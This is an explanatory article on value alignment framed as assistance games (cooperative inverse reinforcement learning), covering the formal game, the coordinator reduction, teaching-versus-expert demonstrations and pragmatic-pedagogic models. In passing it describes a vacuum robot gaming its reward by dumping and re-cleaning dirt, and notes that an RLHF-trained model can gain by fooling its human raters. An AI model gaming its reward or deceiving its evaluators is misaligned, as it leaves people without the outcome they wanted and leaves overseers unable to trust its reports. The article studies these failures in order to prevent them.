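# Value alignment as a game between a human and a robot: equilibrium solutions and their limits

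## The alignment problem stated as a game

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what the people it serves want, which may differ from what they tell it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied it as a two-player cooperative game. A human and a robot (meaning any AI system) receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to learn this from her actions while already trying to help her. Most researchers now call this an assistance game. The first version was called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

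The worry behind the game is much older than the game itself. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene once they have started. He warned that anyone using such a machine should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually have in mind, and not just something that resembles it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener attributed the trouble to poor communication between two parties, foreign to each other, who are supposed to share a purpose. The game, introduced fifty-six years later, starts from a similar premise.

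The obvious remedy, stating the purpose more carefully, is hard to carry out. In reinforcement learning, a designer states the purpose as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens, and the machine learns the behavior that collects the most reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced CIRL, borrows an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up some dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again until the battery runs out, because the designer rewarded the act of cleaning rather than a clean floor. Rewarding a clean floor would fix this, but the robot might then earn more by shutting the dog out of the house, and the designer would have to foresee that too. Some tasks are hard to specify even without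 loopholes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off the things a driver cares about, though an expert can demonstrate the result.

### Reading the reward off behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behavior, assuming that the behavior was optimal or nearly so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behavior from it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for IRL and encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any one behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits all behavior because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, they used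 a heuristic that favored rewards under which the observed behavior was better than its alternatives by the widest margin.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. The first is that the robot may adopt the reward function as its own. If it watches someone in the morning and correctly learns that she wants coffee, it will then want coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. This is easy to fix. The robot keeps one fixed objective, to maximize *her* reward, and uses what it learns about her only to pursue that objective better.

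The other, more serious flaw is that IRL assumes the human is an expert who does the task as if nobody were watching, and such an expert is often a poor teacher. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would stop to explain these things, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup and get it wrong. IRL doesn't allow for this, because the human acts optimally alone while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that the learning problem needed two active players, which made it a game.

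### A kitchen and some vocabulary

Describing the game takes about a dozen standard terms from planning and game theory. A simplified version of the kitchen test case in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) is enough to introduce them. A woman wants to make either soup or salad. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Toast goes with both, and only the robot can purée or toast.

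A *state* is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, such as "the tomatoes are chopped, the bread is sliced, and there is no spinach on the counter." An *action* is a single move, like chopping the spinach. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for what a player does in each situation. Players receive *reward* as they act, and *discounting* makes later reward count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a dinner worth 1 now is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. When a single planner can see the full state, and the next state depends only on the present one and the action taken, the planning problem is a Markov decision process. The robot cannot see which dinner the woman has in mind, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

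What the robot has in place of that knowledge is a *belief*, a probability for each possible dinner. Say it starts at one half each. *Bayes' rule* tells it how to revise: multiply the old probability of each dinner by the probability that she would have acted as she did if that were the dinner she wanted, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. To use the rule, the robot needs some account of how she chooses. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are more likely and worse ones still happen:

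P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ))

Here θ is the *reward parameter*, the hidden quantity that determines what she wants (soup or salad), and Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s when the reward parameter is θ. The sum is over all the actions available to her. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely her choices track value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and in the limit of infinite β she always picks a best action.

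She now chooses between chopping tomatoes and chopping spinach. An action has value 1 if it fits the dinner she wants and 0 if it spoils it. If she wants salad, both actions have value 1 and she takes each with probability one half, whatever β is. If she wants soup, tomatoes have value 1 and spinach 0, so with β = 1 she chops tomatoes with probability 0.73. When she chops tomatoes, the robot's belief that she wants soup rises from 0.50 to 0.59. With β = 5 it would rise to 0.665, and it can't exceed two thirds for any β, because a person who wants salad also chops tomatoes half the time. This illustrates IRL's second flaw, since chopping tomatoes is a perfectly efficient step toward soup but leaves the robot in real doubt about what she wants.

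The robot moves next. Puréeing the tomatoes is worth 1 if she wants soup and 0 if she wants salad. Toasting the bread suits either dinner but makes it late, so it is worth 0.62 in both cases. A robot that assumes her β is 1 expects 0.59 from puréeing, so it toasts the bread. A robot that assumes her β is 5 expects 0.665, so it purées the tomatoes. Each robot has chosen its *best response*, the policy that earns the most given the other player's policy. They act differently after seeing the same tomatoes only because they make different assumptions about how error-prone she is. Much of the later argument about assistance games concerns that assumption.

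An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. (For a human who errs, the response given by her assumed decision model replaces the best response.) A game can have several equilibria. Suppose the human can also hold up a ladle or a bowl without reducing the reward. If the robot takes the ladle to mean soup, she does best to raise the ladle when she wants soup, and the robot does best to keep reading it that way. The reverse convention is also an equilibrium. So is an arrangement in which she waves either object at random and the robot ignores it, since neither gains by changing alone, but this one yields less reward. The *optimal joint policy* is the pair with the highest expected shared reward. It is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be much worse.

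### The definition, and one round of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, written as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Which foods are out, and whether they are chopped, puréed or toasted |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Both can chop; only the robot can purée or toast |
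| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Chopped tomatoes in the blender become purée |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Soup, salad |
| R | The reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | 1 when the dinner she wants is ready |
| P₀ | The starting distribution over the state and θ together | An empty counter, with soup and salad equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 0.9 |

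Before play starts, chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not. Then the steps repeat. Both players look at the current state, and each picks an action. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each sees what the other did. The world moves to a new state according to T. Over the whole game each pair of policies, πᴴ for the human and πᴿ for the robot, has an expected return

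J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where the average runs over the draw of θ as well as over everything that happens afterwards. There is one J for the two of them. If the woman's dinner comes sooner when the robot knows what she wants, she has a reason to show it, even at some cost to her own progress, and the robot has a reason to find out. Nobody has to add teaching or learning to the reward as an extra goal.

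In the 2016 definition, both players receive the reward, but the robot's policy depends only on past states and actions. If the robot could observe its rewards, it could often infer θ from them directly, and the woman's behavior would matter much less. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) show how this works in practice in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. The training program draws a target house from a collection, shows it to a simulated human and hides it from the assistant. It scores every block against the target and uses the score to train the assistant, but the assistant has to act without seeing the target. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), the assistant does see the reward after each round, but never the reward that a different action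 would have produced.

The order of moves also varies from paper to paper, and it determines whether the robot can act on the human's latest hint at once or has to wait a step. In the 2016 version, the human and robot move simultaneously. Fisac and colleagues let the human see the robot's move before she chooses hers, reasoning that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have the human go first and the robot respond.

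θ can encode nearly anything. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task it might be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. They also contrast the game with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Under RLHF, people score the answers but take no part in the task, and a model can gain by fooling them. In an assistance game, the robot's payoff depends on θ itself, so the robot gains nothing by deceiving the human about how well the task is going. To get this theoretical advantage in training, however, someone has to supply the true θ to score against, which is simple for a Minecraft house but much harder for most of what people want.

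### What the definition takes for granted

The tuple is very general in most respects, but it has some strong assumptions built in. Chance draws the parameter θ once and it never changes, so the model does not fit a woman who starts on soup and decides halfway through that she would rather have salad. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preference differ from round to round, and their guarantees still hold, but only if nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The assistant's actions today therefore cannot change what the human wants tomorrow, which is a considerable restriction for an assistant that talks to someone every day.

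In the game, the human also knows θ fully from the start, whereas real people often find out what they like by trying it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a human who is still learning her own reward, and finds that a robot that ignores her learning can leave her worse off than having no robot. Some critics doubt that there is any fixed reward for her to know.

The definition also treats the starting distribution P₀ as common knowledge, which means that both players know it and each knows that the other does. The human therefore knows the belief the robot started from, and she has seen everything it has seen. If she also knows what the robot assumes about her policy, she can use Bayes' rule to work out what it now believes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on this when they let her policy depend on the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues concede that no actual person can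 do this calculation, and assume that she estimates the belief from the robot's behavior, with her mistakes counted as noise in her choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also assumes common knowledge when it recasts the game as a signalling game, in which a sender with private information passes a message to a receiver, who then acts. The sender's private information includes both her tastes and the random errors in her choices, and the distributions of both are common knowledge.

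A shared prior can also be wrong. If P₀ gives the true θ a probability of zero, Bayes' rule will never raise it, however much the robot watches. This is a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the robot's model of the human or the reward and the truth.

Both players see the whole state of the world. The robot is uncertain only about θ, and the human only about what the robot will do next. The definition excludes cases where either player misses part of the state, such as when the robot is in the next room or the human hasn't noticed that the bread is burning. The game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group of people with competing aims as an extension worth studying, and compare it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who want different things.

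### Employers, employees and hidden goals

Economists had long studied the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another. An employer (the principal) wants profit, but an employee (the agent) also wants other things, so the employer has to design pay that makes the employee's self-interest serve the firm. The title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the subject, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, also fits the vacuum robot.

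In the economists' principal–agent models, the two parties want different things because the agent is a person with desires of his own. In an assistance game, the human and the robot share a goal, but the robot does not know what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from this gap in information, since designers who could characterize the right reward function could program it in. The game therefore keeps the informational half of the principal–agent problem and drops the half about incentives, which makes it cooperative. A skeptic should probably question this omission most, because the game assumes that the robot's only motive is to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Solving the game does not show whether engineers can build a machine with exactly that motive.

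The nearest technical forerunner drops incentives as well, and differs on the human. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, consider a user who picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant who sees her actions but not the goal. The two take turns, the assistant may pass, and all rewards count from the user's point of view. Their model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, is a tuple with nine entries:

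⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩

G is the set of goals, A and A′ are the sets of actions available to the user and the assistant, and I_S and I_G are the initial distributions over states and goals. Given these, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden part is the goal, which stays fixed during an episode. Each goal corresponds to one of several similar worlds, and the assistant isn't told which one it is in.

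The important part of the model for this comparison is π, the user's policy. The model takes π as given, like the laws of motion, and π "need not be optimal in any sense", so it can describe a clumsy or forgetful user as easily as an expert. When the developers do not know π, the assistant learns it, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational. But treating π as given makes the user part of the environment. The robot can treat her tomato-chopping as evidence about her goal, and she cannot decide to chop something else because the robot is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the hidden-goal model a special case of theirs in what θ can encode, but they identify the treatment of the human as the crucial difference, because she has a reason to teach the robot only if she is a player in the game.

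The older approach is still used. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both papers with the idea of an assistance game, and they train their Minecraft assistant by fixing a model of the human in advance and looking for the best response to it, which is essentially the problem Fern and colleagues posed. The approach persists because the 2016 tuple has no entry for the human's policy, which leaves her free to teach but means that anyone who wants to solve the game must first specify how she will behave.

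## First view: human and robot should follow the best joint plan

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fill this gap by choosing the human's and robot's policies together. Their solution is the optimal joint policy, the pair of policies with the highest expected return J.

The argument for this view is that J measures the human's own reward, so a pair of policies that maximizes J is the best she can get. Any other proposal, such as having her act as usual while the robot watches and infers her reward, is also a pair of policies, so it can at most match the optimal pair. Anyone who recommends a different pair therefore needs to explain why the human and robot can't achieve the optimal one.

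### The imaginary coordinator

Perhaps nobody can compute the best joint plan. When several agents share a reward but each sees only part of the situation, their planning problem is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for an ordinary POMDP, which has one agent.

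Their proof illustrates the extra difficulty. It turns a tiling puzzle into a game in which two agents each see the position of one square in a huge grid and name a tile to put there. The environment then checks whether the two tiles are consistent. For instance, the agents must name the same tile if they saw the same square, and compatible tiles if they saw neighboring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other sees, so they can be sure of passing only if both have settled on the same correct tiling of the whole grid.

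An assistance game involves much less private information, because the human sees everything the robot sees and only θ is hidden from the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to apply a method from control theory, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* for teams of controllers who share some of their information. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives every player a *prescription*, a rule that maps the player's private information to an action, and the players apply their rules. The coordinator can dictate any plan the players could follow on their own, and the players can follow any plan the coordinator could dictate, with the same expected result. The players' problem therefore reduces to a problem with a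 single decision-maker, the coordinator.

In the smallest example that Nayyar and colleagues give, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each picks one of two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so a brute-force search evaluates 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator needs only 32 evaluations in total.

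In the soup-or-salad kitchen, the coordinator sees the counter and all past moves but doesn't know which dinner the woman wants. It might give her the prescription "if soup, chop tomatoes; if salad, chop spinach." The robot has no private information, so its prescription is just an action, such as toasting the bread. If she then chops tomatoes, the coordinator knows she wants soup because it wrote the rule. Without the rule, the robot could never assign soup a probability above two thirds. She is no worse off starting a salad with spinach. If she makes no errors, the rule raises the average value of the robot's next move from 0.655 to 0.81.

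Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so the coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a reward parameter. There are |S| × |Θ| such pairs, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and two possible dinners gives 2,000. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations so far, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. The first theorem of the 2016 paper is that every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which, for any pair of policies in the game, some policy earns the same return.

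When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted the paper, one reviewer called the proof "either wrong or not clear enough." The proof had the robot simulate the coordinator, and the reviewer didn't see how it could, since the coordinator's choices include a rule for the human. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), explains this step. The theorem holds because the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so the robot and the human can each work out the coordinator's whole instruction and carry out their own part.

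It also explains why the robot's belief is enough for optimal play. An agent in a POMDP can act optimally on its current belief about the hidden state, without remembering how it formed that belief. The coordinator sees exactly what the robot sees, so they have the same belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends on those and θ. The robot doesn't need to remember that she chopped tomatoes at the second step and paused at the fifth, only how likely it now is that she wants soup. This holds when the two policies are chosen together. As Nayyar and colleagues point out, if one player keeps reacting to old details of the shared history, the other may need those details too to predict what the first will do.

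The coordinator still has many options at every step, because it chooses among rules that name a human action for every possible θ. There are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| such rules, and each can be paired with any of the |Aᴿ| robot actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking game in which each player can prepare one of three ingredients or wait. If θ can be one of two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at every step. With ten recipes, it has more than four million. In 2016 the reduction mainly showed that the problem was far easier than a general Dec-POMDP, though still hard. Malik and colleagues later found a faster planning method that avoids listing the rules.

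### Paperclips and staples

There is little point in computing the optimal joint policy unless it differs noticeably from ordinary behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test whether it does in apprenticeship learning, where a robot watches a human do a task and then does a related task alone. They model this as a game with a learning phase, in which the human and robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts by itself. Once deployed, the robot gets no more evidence about θ, so its best policy is to maximize the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by its belief. In the example below, that means acting as if θ were equal to its mean under that belief.

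A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. At the start, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human moves first and makes two staples (0,2), one of each (1,1), or two paperclips (2,0). The robot sees her choice and then makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). It can make 100 items if it makes both kinds but only 90 if it makes just one.

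An expert, in the sense that IRL assumes, chooses whatever gives the most reward on her own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. The robot's best response to her is to run IRL. If she makes two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼. It then makes 90 staples, because at that mean they are worth 67.5, while 50 of each item are worth 50. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, while 90 of either item alone would be worth 45.

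Now keep that robot fixed and let the human choose again, this time taking its response into account:

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (0,90) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | (50,50) | 51 | 51.00 |
| (2,0) | (90,0) | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. The total value, including what the robot makes, is then 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot produces a mixture worth 50 instead of staples worth 45.90, and the total rises to 51. The robot concludes that θ is exactly one half, which is slightly wrong, but it still does what she would want. She can use (1,1) as a signal because an expert would almost never choose it.

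She should switch from staples to making one of each at the value of θ where the two totals are equal. Setting 92(1 − θ) = 51 gives 1 − θ = 51/92, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The upper limit comes from 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is to make one of each whenever θ is in [41/92, 51/92].

The robot's responses are still best once it knows her new rule. Two staples now imply that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, which favors staples more strongly than before. One of each implies that θ is in the middle interval, with a mean of one half, which favors the mixture. Neither player can improve by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the optimal one.

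The example proves the paper's third theorem, that in some apprenticeship games expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that runs IRL. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br means "best response to." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers of apprenticeship systems should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly, which violates the system's assumption that users demonstrate as experts.

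The human gains little from the new teaching rule. Under the uniform prior, it raises the pair's average total from 69.00 with expert demonstration to about 69.27, an improvement of 0.4%. The rule helps only in the middle interval, where θ falls about 11% of the time. The improvement there rises from zero at the edges to almost 5 near the center, which adds 25/92, or 0.27, to the average. The pair would average 51.5 if the robot learned nothing and made the mixture every time, and 69.28 if it knew θ from the start. Expert demonstration therefore already yields nearly all the benefit of learning in this game, and teaching adds almost all of the small remainder.

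A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depended on the human and the robot having different actions to choose from. In this example it does. Suppose the robot's options were the human's multiplied by 45, so that its mixture was (45,45). The mixture would then never beat the better specialty, and an expert's choice would already reveal everything the robot needed to know. The theorem establishes only that such games exist. Showing that they are common or that their stakes are large would require other evidence.

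### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for that evidence in a simulated navigation task. Searching all the policies is feasible when each player has three actions, but not for routes across a map, so they needed an approximation. They assumed that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, with θ as the weights. A robot that runs IRL on such a reward tries to reproduce the demonstration's feature counts, meaning how much of each feature the route collects. The human should therefore show it a route whose counts resemble those of the behavior she eventually wants. Their rule picks the route τ that maximizes

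φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature counts of the route, and φ_θ is the feature counts expected from someone who acts on the true θ. The first term is the reward she earns along the route. The second, weighted by η, is a penalty for showing the robot an unrepresentative route. When η = 0, the rule produces the expert demonstration.

In the learning phase, the simulated human steers the robot from the middle of a grid. The robot then starts again from a random square and acts alone. Each feature is a smooth bump around a point whose location both players know, and their weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 reward functions and compared expert with instructive demonstrations on the same rewards, once with 3 features and once with 10. The robot always used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard version that allows for noisy demonstrations.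 The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on the reward function it inferred instead of the true one.

An expert demonstration goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the peak is and little else. In the illustrated example, the instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. In the figures from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. The distance between the inferred and true reward vectors fell from 9.7 to 1.0 with 3 features, but only from 15.3 to 13.3 with 10. With 10 features, the robot still had the reward largely wrong, yet it lost only about a quarter as much reward as it did with expert demonstrations, presumably because the instructive demonstration conveyed the parts that mattered for navigation.

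These gains are far larger than the 0.4% in the office-supplies game. They come from the players' different starting positions, since both players move the same robot on the same grid and so have the same actions. A route from the center to the peak is little help to a robot that starts in a far corner. Another of the 2016 reviewers asked whether the result arose because the robot saw only one demonstration, which seems a fair worry. Several expert demonstrations from different squares would reveal more of the map, but the experiment did not include them.

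Both players were also programs. The simulated human was given the robot's algorithm and planned around it, while the robot ran ordinary IRL throughout and did not account for being taught. The experiment therefore measures how much a well-informed teacher can help a naive learner. It supports the claim that expert demonstration is a poor choice, but it does not test the full joint plan, in which the human's and robot's strategies are optimized together.

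A follow-up experiment varied β, the coefficient for how rational the robot expects the human to be, while she kept giving instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest at a middling value. At β = 0, the robot treats her route as unrelated to θ and learns nothing from it. At a very high β, it expects only the best route for each θ, so when many values of θ share the same best route, she cannot show which one is hers. In between, the robot regards a detour as unlikely but possible, and more likely under some values of θ than others, so she can use detours to inform it. The middling value worked best because it gave her more routes that the robot would interpret differently, even though she was not making the random errors it assumes.

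### Who agreed to the plan?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing the optimal joint policy from solving the game. The policy is the best the two players can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human learns θ. The coordinator is imaginary, so in a real kitchen someone would have to give both players the same rules before dinner was chosen. A manufacturer can program the robot's half of the plan but not the customer's. The researchers call the assumption that designers could program both players "clearly infeasible in reality," though they suggest that the computed plan might still help train people to be better teachers.

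The robot's half of the plan is no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the human departs from hers. As Malik and colleagues note, it is optimal only if she is perfectly rational, and a human who errs changes the equilibrium. The two can also fail to coordinate without errors, because a game can have several optimal plans, and the human's half of one may not work with the robot's half of another.

Hadfield-Menell constructs such a case. A human trains a robot on a map where lava plays no part. She has one of two equally likely reward functions, which differ only in whether she likes lava or dislikes it just as much. After training, the robot must choose between a map with lava and a map without. The training map has more than one best route, so she can signal her preference by her choice of route without losing any reward. In one optimal plan, the first route means that she likes lava and the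 second that she doesn't. The plan with the meanings swapped is also optimal. If she follows one plan and the robot follows the other, the robot picks the wrong map every time, even though each correctly follows half of an optimal plan.

The 2016 paper mentions in a footnote that there may be several optimal pairs and defers the problem. Letting the players adapt to each other does not generally solve it. Nayyar and colleagues observe that when each player in turn adopts the best response to what the other currently does, the two settle on a pair that neither can improve alone, but that in general is not the best pair.

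In 2026, the problem was still partly unsolved. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues separate computing a joint plan from coordinating on one. They first let a "meta-player" choose both policies, much as the coordinator does, and then show how a human and an assistant who learn separately can come to coordinate over many rounds. To reach the fastest guaranteed learning rate, the two must still agree on a code before play begins, so that the human can use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant which policy to switch to. Whether they could learn as fast without that code is an open question.

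## Second view: the robot should expect to be taught

Strangers can help each other without agreeing on anything first, often without speaking. Fisac and colleagues build their solution on this ability rather than on a plan made in advance. On this view, the robot's policy should respond to how people actually behave, and cognitive scientists have evidence that people who want to be understood behave like teachers. The solution also replaces the perfectly rational human with a Boltzmann-rational one, who makes mistakes.

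A *pedagogic human* chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A *pragmatic robot* assumes that she does this, so it considers why she chose one action over others, much as a listener considers why a speaker chose particular words. Ordinary IRL instead assumes a *literal human*, who acts as if no robot were learning from her, and a *literal robot*, which assumes that she acts that way.

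### Beliefs about beliefs

Without an agreed plan, the two players face an infinite regress of beliefs. The robot in the kitchen needs a belief about which dinner the woman wants. Whether chopping tomatoes will help her depends on how the robot interprets it, so she needs a belief about the robot's belief. To interpret her chopping, the robot then needs a belief about what she thinks it believes, and so on. The optimal joint plan avoids this regress only because both players know both policies before they start.

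Fisac and colleagues found another way out in a model of human teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, consider a teacher who knows which hypothesis h is true and picks an example d to show a learner. Two equations describe them:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h)·P(h)

The teacher favors examples that would lead the learner to the truth, and α measures how strongly. (This is Boltzmann rationality, with α in place of β and the logarithm of the learner's belief as the value.) The learner applies Bayes' rule, assuming that such a teacher chose the example. Each equation refers to the other, so a solution is a pair of rules that satisfies both. At such a *fixed point*, another layer of "she thinks that I think" changes nothing. One way to find it is to start with a teacher who picks true examples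 at random and apply the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing. Shafto and colleagues stress that people needn't go through these steps mentally, since the model describes only the result of the reasoning.

A small game from their appendix shows the effect. The concept is an unbroken segment of a three-cell line, and the teacher labels two of the cells as inside or outside it. Suppose she labels the first cell "in" and the last cell "out." The segment is then either the first cell alone or the first two cells, and a learner who thinks she chose which cells to label at random gives each a probability of one half. But if she had the first cell alone in mind, she could have ruled out every other segment by labeling the second cell "out" and then labeling either of the other cells. One round of this reasoning raises the learner's probability for the two-cell segment to 0.625,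 and further rounds push it toward 1.

Shafto and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version on 73 students. Students playing the teacher conveyed a hidden rectangle with a few points labeled as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners and 97% of their outside points fell close to the edge, as the model predicts. Students who learned from two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners if they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not if they had chosen the points themselves. When one point was inside and the other outside, only students who had already played the teacher followed the prediction, so some of the learners' skill may come from practice as a teacher.

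The model assumes that teacher and learner start from the same prior and agree on which examples fit which hypotheses, though no two people do so exactly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that the fixed point is continuous in these assumptions, so a slight disagreement shifts the resulting plans only slightly. But continuity alone does not limit the damage from a large disagreement.

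### Four equations

Fisac and colleagues change only the teacher's goal when they apply the model to assistance games. Shafto's teacher wants the learner to believe the truth, but the woman in the kitchen wants dinner, so she tries to raise the expected reward rather than the robot's belief in the right θ. She has a reason to teach only insofar as a better-informed robot is more help.

Let b be the robot's belief, and let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect from state s if she does aᴴ and the robot does aᴿ. Her choice comes first:

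(1) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

This is the earlier Boltzmann rule, except that the value now depends on b. An action that would mislead the robot has a lower Q even if it is a good step in the recipe. The rule includes the robot's move aᴿ because in this version the human sees it before she chooses.

The robot then revises its belief with Bayes' rule, using her policy as the likelihood:

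(2) b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)·b(θ)

It picks the move with the highest expected value, averaging over the dinners she might want and the actions she might take:

(3) πᴿ(s, b) = argmax over aᴿ of Σ Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)·πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)·b(θ), summed over aᴴ and θ

The last equation defines Q as the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows:

(4) Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ·E[Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ)]

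Here s′ is the next state, b′ comes from (2), her next action aᴴ′ comes from (1), and the robot's next move comes from (3). Because Q accounts for the future belief, it includes the value of giving her a chance to show what she wants.

In an ordinary POMDP, the planner knows in advance how likely each observation is in each hidden state, so it can define the belief update before planning. In this game, the robot observes the human's actions, and their likelihoods depend on Q, the value function she uses to choose them. But Q depends on how the robot will act after its update, so the update depends on a function the robot is still computing. Fisac and colleagues handle this by working backward from the end of the task. On the last move there is no future, so Q equals the reward. At each earlier move, they look for a Q and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

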